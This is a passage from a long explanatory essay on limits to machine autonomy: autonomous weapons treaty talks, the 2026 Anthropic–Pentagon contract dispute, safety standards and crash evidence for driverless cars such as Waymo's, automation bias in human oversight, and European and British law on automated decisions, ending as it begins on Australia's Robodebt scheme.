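A second proposal appeals to human dignity. The European ethics group gave this reason for objecting to managing people like objects or data. In court, a defendant can speak to a judge who knows what losing ten years would mean. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a middle position, letting judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, but not treat its score as decisive. In care, dignity sometimes favours the machine, because some patients would rather be washed by a device than by a stranger. Carers can ask patients which they prefer, which is impossible with the target of a weapon.

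Others think only people should exercise public power. When a state locks someone up, they argue, the decision should be traceable to an official who has legal authority, can give reasons and can lose the job. This test covers sentencing, killing in war (since soldiers act for a state) and the detention of psychiatric patients, but not most nursing. It also covers speeding fines that camera systems issue automatically, which many countries tolerate, so it needs some threshold of seriousness. A later section deals with software that decides benefit claims.

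The last test, which is closest to Weizenbaum's own concern, covers relationships that are valuable because a person takes part in them. The clearest example is sitting with a dying patient. Some philosophers would add punishment, because they think a sentence expresses a community's condemnation and only a member of the community can condemn. The test has little bearing on war. Even in care, it supports a right to human company more than a ban on machines, because a patient with no visitors may be glad to have a machine to talk to.

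Caring for the sick involves many tasks, and most of them could go to a machine that did them well. The case for leaving sentencing to people is stronger. Killing in war meets all of the first three tests, and the debate about limits has gone furthest there.

### Meaningful human control

The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Simple versions are decades old. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow to do it, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

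Meaningful human control requires that a person understand a weapon and be able to direct its use of force, not merely press a button. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. A commander might send a drone to destroy tanks in a small valley for one hour, after scouts have confirmed that the civilians have left. The drone chooses which tank to hit and nobody approves the strike, but the commander knows fairly well what will happen. She might also send the same drone over a whole province for a week, to attack anyone carrying a rifle. That could include a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier trying to surrender. She presses one button in each case, but she controls the result only in the valley, because she cannot have considered the farmer or the soldier when she sent the drone over the province.

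In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wanted humans to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of human control with two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it. The definition does not require anyone to watch the machine. A drone that would still strike a tank after the crew had raised a white flag fails the first condition,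 even with an operator at the screen. American policy is more loosely worded. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and left officials to decide what was appropriate.

### Arguments about autonomous weapons

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a machine that kills has put a person into a category, and nobody has considered whether that particular person has to die. Critics usually reply that soldiers who fire a shell from twenty kilometres away don't consider their individual victims either. Defenders can answer that in that case someone at least judged that there was a target to hit. This answer has some force against weapons that attack people based on sensor readings,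 but very little against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, therefore particularly emphasises banning autonomous systems that target people.

The argument from reliability is that machines may make mistakes in applying the law of war. That law requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, to spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sensors can't measure whether harm is excessive, because that is a value judgement. A fault in a program also affects every drone that runs it, while a frightened soldier's misreading is limited to one scene. The enemy will look for such program faults.

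Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until it is sure. Arkin points to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

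These figures show that the human standard is lower than people like to think, but they do not show that machines meet it, and armies publish little that would let outsiders check. Fewer mistakes per strike also may not mean fewer mistakes in total. If an autonomous weapon kills half as many civilians per strike, but its low cost leads an army to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Still, if Arkin's machines existed and armies used them sparingly, the argument from reliability would favour them, and only the arguments from dignity and accountability could support a permanent ban.

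A soldier who shoots a prisoner can be held accountable at trial, but if a machine does it, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the killing. A later section examines this problem for machines in general. Campaigners conclude that a commander has to be involved enough in each attack to be held responsible for it.

Russia and some other governments reply that the existing law of war is enough. Its rules apply to every weapon, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether a new weapon would break the law. But each state does the checking itself, usually in private, and the rules do not specify how large an area or how many hours a commander may leave to a machine. States have also banned specific weapons that general rules already covered. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

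### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The blinding-laser ban belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Pressure for a treaty grew during 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an August appeal in which the two organisations warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on the subject on 29 October. The same article describes a draft mandate by Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028.

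The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. But the convention works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology.

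Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces changes to the draft text over the last two days of negotiations. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal as disputed. In a closed meeting on Friday, someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what that was. The majority then dropped the presumption that the result would be a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

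Under the agreed text, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will not decide whether it will be legally binding until it has been drafted. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, covered only "elements of an instrument". The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to the ICRC (2026), its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued before the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond human control.

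Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, thinks willing states must now pursue one outside the convention. The treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) came from such talks, where no single state could block them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these countries would still put some pressure on arms makers and allies, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. States might also leave it, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, recently left the landmine treaty.

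### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the American company Anthropic and the US government fought over the same limit in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, the US defence ministry, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

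Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen when they wrote the existing law. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

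The Pentagon held that no supplier may have a veto over the armed forces. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon still refused to promise a supplier that it would not do these things. The refusal is understandable, because a contractual promise gives the supplier grounds to dispute what counts as a breach, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, complained that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception.

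On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential to national security and use a different law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and commenting that "we are very close here".

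Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because one of the laws sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most points. The 2010 law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do so, since it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, but said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

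In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of software the army depends on.

The appeals court largely agreed with that reasoning on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit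 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling does not affect the 2018 designation, which remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

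Both courts ruled on procurement law, fair procedure and free speech, and neither had to decide whether a machine may kill without a person's decision. Further appeals will mostly settle how much pressure a government may put on a supplier. Retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but they too could argue only about the designation.

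Trump and Hegseth raised a fair democratic objection, though in very rude terms. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can set limits on an army could later set worse ones. The company's limits were also weak protection for the public. They existed only in its contracts, and the San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. They covered only one supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

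But the ministry's answer, "all lawful uses", permits whatever legislators have not forbidden. Congress wrote both of the statutes that Hegseth used, but they deal with securing supply chains, not with how much a weapon may do by itself. Congress had only a small formal role in the dispute. Hegseth sent letters to several committees about the designation under the 2010 law, as that law required, but he did not describe in them what milder measures he had considered.

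In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. For other weapons, the main American rule on human judgement was the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

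## How safe must a machine be before it acts unsupervised?

Hardly anyone thinks driving should be reserved for people on principle. For tasks like this, people debate how well a machine must perform before it can work unsupervised. Driverless cars are the best-documented example, because police record crashes and companies record miles. Even with these records, governments have to decide how much danger to accept, and they have not all decided the same way.

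### Four standards

The lowest standard seriously discussed for self-driving cars is the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, reports that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, sober drivers have fatal crashes at roughly 60% of the average rate. A self-driving car 10% safer than average would meet the standard, but a sober driver who switched to it might put herself and others at greater risk.

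Great Britain has set a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims: that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that their use make the roads safer overall. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft of these principles. A car that is 10% better than the average driver would probably not meet the standard. It is hard to be sure because nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash, since records of how far people drive do not separate them from everyone else.

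The draft therefore describes how a car should behave. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would require a car to drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. The British government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early deployments to be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and the results would arrive only after ministers had approved the car. These are good reasons, but a car that satisfies every examiner can still have a rare fault that kills people.

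In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister proposed a third standard, which it called a positive balance of risks. Under this standard, the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. This differs from the average-driver standard because total harm also depends on how far people travel. If cars that are 10% safer per mile lead people to travel 12% further, slightly more people die than before. A standard based only on total harm would also permit the vans in the earlier example, which halved deaths overall but doubled them among cyclists. The German commission put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, so it might have rejected those vans. The British draft includes a more explicit instruction for makers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

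The last option is to demand that machines be much better than people. The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered one version of this, requiring a car to be as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. A standard this strict would keep cars off the road that already prevent most injuries. The British government rejected any standard above "careful and competent" for now, arguing that nobody has defined a higher one and that it would go beyond a planned international regulation and delay the benefits.

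Members of the public had some part in the British choice. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% did not, and the UK government recorded that none of the opponents thought it too strict. Researchers also ran six workshops in three places, where participants gave the standard moderate support and liked it more once they understood it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase vague, and one suggested using the advanced driving test instead. All this was consultation in the sense used earlier, because Parliament set the minimum and a minister decides whether to go above it.

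### How many miles would prove it?

Whichever standard a government picks, it needs a way to tell whether a car meets it. The obvious method is to drive the car a long way and count the deaths. Simple mathematics shows how far the car must be driven for the count to be informative.

Suppose fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly exp(−rn) when r is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a distance that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a fatal crash. Setting exp(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is about 3, so the car must drive about 3/r miles without a fatal crash.

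In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so 3/r is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The website Driverless Future points out that this calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, some of which kill several people. Correcting for that raises the distance to roughly 300 million miles.

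The calculation also assumes that no one dies during the test. After a single death, the tester needs about 435 million miles for the same confidence. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far longer when the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer, which would take their imaginary fleet about 500 years. By the same formula, a car with a death rate 10% lower would need about 51 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

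Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. In practice, companies put cars on the road after simulations and limited testing and gathered the rest of the evidence while carrying passengers, which made the people on those streets part of the test whether or not they knew it.

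### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

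Much depends on how the company estimated what human drivers would have done. For its own cars it used the crash reports that federal rules require, which cover every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off. For people, it used police records and official mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then made several adjustments:

- Police never hear about some 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for them.
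- Crowded districts have more crashes, so the company gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
- It counted the vehicles in crashes, and not the crashes, because a typical crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human crashes would make the cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

The allowance for unreported crashes relies on a national estimate, which may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. There were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo made no allowance for unreported human crashes in that figure. Newer cars don't explain the gap either. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

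Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The result is convincing for injuries on city streets in these five areas. However, the comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones, so it does not prove that the cars match a careful and competent driver, although a gap of 82% is large enough that they may well do so. The record also covers only one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of every operator that files federal crash reports, notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage.

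The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but the formula's 275 million would be enough only if nobody died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and some have been fatal. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the whole distance, so a couple more or fewer deaths would change the comparison. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

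Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A car that avoids so many of these crashes probably also kills people less often than human drivers do, but a rare software fault could kill without first causing a run of lesser injuries. If the cars cut deaths by the same 82%, about 450 million miles would give Waymo a good chance of proving it. But the company keeps changing its software, so the total combines miles from many versions, and a fault in the newest could be hard to see in the average.

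### The cost of waiting

More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to estimate how delaying driverless cars would affect road deaths. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average driver, and improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

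Introducing the cars early saves more lives, partly because they are in use for more years and partly because driving more miles helps them improve faster. Waymo's record has strengthened this argument since 2017, because its cars are far more than 10% safer in terms of injuries. Earlier in 2026, when its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days.

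The argument is also a reply to one of the main reasons for giving the public a say, which is that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from driverless cars. They never agreed to the larger risk from human drivers either. A city that keeps Waymo out to protect pedestrians may be exposing them to more danger. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they get blamed for crashes by driverless cars they allowed, but seldom for crashes they could have prevented by allowing those cars.

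Extra traffic is unlikely to cancel a gain of this size. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, driverless cars would have to cover more than five times the distance they replaced before injuries rose. (Waymo's website puts the break-even point at an 80% increase in travel, which understates the company's case.)

The weak point is that, by Kalra's own earlier method, nobody could confirm that a car causes 10% fewer deaths without tens of billions of miles of driving. A regulator who approved a car as 10% safer might therefore be approving one that was 10% worse. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one bad crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time to allow the cars on the road was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. At the time, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, the delivery-van company, though RAND states that this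 had no influence on the work.

So the case against delay is very strong for a car with a record like Waymo's, on the kind of road where that record was set. It is much weaker for a company with no record, or for a car with an established record that is moving to a new kind of road.

### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Freeways were a new kind of road for Waymo. The company stopped using them in May 2026 after several of its taxis drove into sections closed for construction, and it began to return in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three of its cars entered another active construction zone, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same month, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

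On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and fixes. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere, though its taxis still run on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

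The order is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them to compare, and entering a construction zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash on any road. The department was judging behaviour, much as the British draft would. Its decision seems reasonable, because a near miss at freeway speed among people on foot is a serious warning, three cars made the same mistake, and the company had already had one chance to fix the problem. But passengers who now take the freeway with a human driver may be in more danger than they would have been in a Waymo, and nobody has the data to tell whether they are.

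### San Francisco's hearing

Some objections to driverless cars have little to do with how often they crash. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless passenger services alongside the DMV, met to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Members of the public spoke for more than six hours. Some blind residents said the cars gave them independence, with no driver to refuse a guide dog. Taxi drivers and union members feared for their jobs. The fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews, and the city wanted to delay the expansion.

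The commission approved it by three votes to one. The governor appoints its members, and the city had no vote.

Less than two months later, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for about six metres as it tried to pull over. The hearing had not stopped Cruise's driverless service, but after the crash the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year.

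The firefighters' complaints did have an effect, but it took longer. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill by Phil Ting, who represented part of San Francisco, and the DMV implemented it through new rules in April 2026. Companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can also cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Collision statistics don't include ambulance delays, so regulators could easily have missed the problem without the city's evidence.

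Opponents worried about jobs had less success. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The April 2026 rules allowed such trucks on California's roads with a permit. The California State Assembly (2026) held a hearing on the changes on 8 June, about six weeks after the DMV made them. No safety standard would have settled the argument over jobs, because a truck safer than any human driver could still put its driver out of work.

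People who live where companies test their cars have had even less say. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although a safety driver was at the wheel. California allowed tests with nobody at the wheel that year. Coren (2018) reported in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that companies had to notify local governments of tests in their area, though they did not have to ask for consent.

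## Does keeping a human in charge solve the problem?

The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. Most proposals for limiting machine autonomy depend on someone in a similar role, such as a caseworker who approves each refusal of benefits or an engineer who can press a stop button. That person may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. The idea is popular because it seems to let an organisation keep most of the machine's speed while a human still judges each case.

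### Four ways to involve a person

Suppose an agency uses software to assess claims for a disability benefit. A caseworker could approve every decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". She could watch the decisions go out and stop the system if something looked wrong (a human "on the loop"). She could review a batch at the end of each week, or hear appeals. Approving each decision first delays every claimant a little. The other arrangements let some wrong decisions take effect before anybody notices, and appeals help only people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do it.

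Whichever form the agency picks, the caseworker needs enough time for each case and information besides the machine's output. If she sees only a score of 34 and the word "refuse", she can only agree or guess, whereas with the medical letters she can form her own view. She has to know benefits law and where the software tends to go wrong. She also needs the authority to change the result, and she must be able to disagree without penalty. If her manager asks her to justify every override but never an approval, she will soon learn to approve whatever the machine recommends.

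Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes most of these conditions in its draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must step in before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds from earlier advice that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the machine, and that organisations should investigate when reviewers routinely agree with it.

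Watching a machine is harder than it sounds. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. The supervisor of a machine that seldom fails has almost nothing to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hard parts and less practice at them.

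### How many mistakes do people catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People then fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had American students use a flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

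Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even experts. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating, supposedly from an AI system, of how suspicious it looked. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

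Teaching people about AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had more training than most workplaces would provide.

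*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects similar evidence from public services. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have tended to make the opposite error. In several places they often overrode a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

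Green counts the judges' overrides as harmful. The harm is hard to dispute for the racial disparity but less clear for the extra detentions, because a judge may know something the program does not measure, such as a threat against a particular witness. Green cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of a program's errors. It probably helped that they could consult the report and the family's records as well as the program's score.

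In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved results on tasks that people did better, but where the AI was better, the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. If that pattern holds, human review will become harder to defend on accuracy as machines improve, although an average may hide a few disasters that a person would have prevented.

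Workload makes these problems worse. Suppose the agency's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. One reviewer working eight hours without breaks has about 29 seconds for each decision. If she catches 30% of the errors, she corrects 6 and misses 14. She will also overturn some correct decisions. If she overturns just 1% of the 980 correct ones, she adds about 10 errors, for a total of about 24, compared with 20 from the software alone.

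### What the law promises

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green mainly objects that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, which they mostly can't. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency and its supplier blame the official who signed the decision.

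The best-known promise of human involvement is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

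Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender that pays a clerk to click "confirm" can argue that the article does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

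Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software that assesses claims for public benefits or sorts job applications. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. For most systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

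Britain has loosened its limits on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In most cases, organisations may now let a machine decide alone if they tell the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A ban with exceptions still applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

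The same act is stricter about what counts as a human decision. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a clerk who just clicks "confirm" no longer changes its legal status. However, a minister can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The ICO's draft also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A benefit formula is arguably such a rule too, so whether automated benefit decisions are excluded may depend on how the regulator defines a simple rule.

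In recruitment, employers can easily believe that people are making decisions when software is making them. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Most said that their software only supported the hiring manager. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical arrangement in which the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every application, but she reads only the green ones and some of the amber ones, and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software rejected those applicants, although a person chose the successful ones.

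A right to human review after the decision helps only if the rejected applicant uses it. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so, and that the harm may be done before anyone responds. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that governments and their suppliers should have to find faulty systems themselves.

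### Robodebt

Australia already had an ombudsman, an appeals tribunal and government lawyers when it began the debt recovery scheme later known as Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, the retired judge who led a royal commission on the scheme, recounts its history in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with tax records. A mismatch did not prove a debt. Each year officers selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, checked each one, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, required the employer to provide exact pay details.

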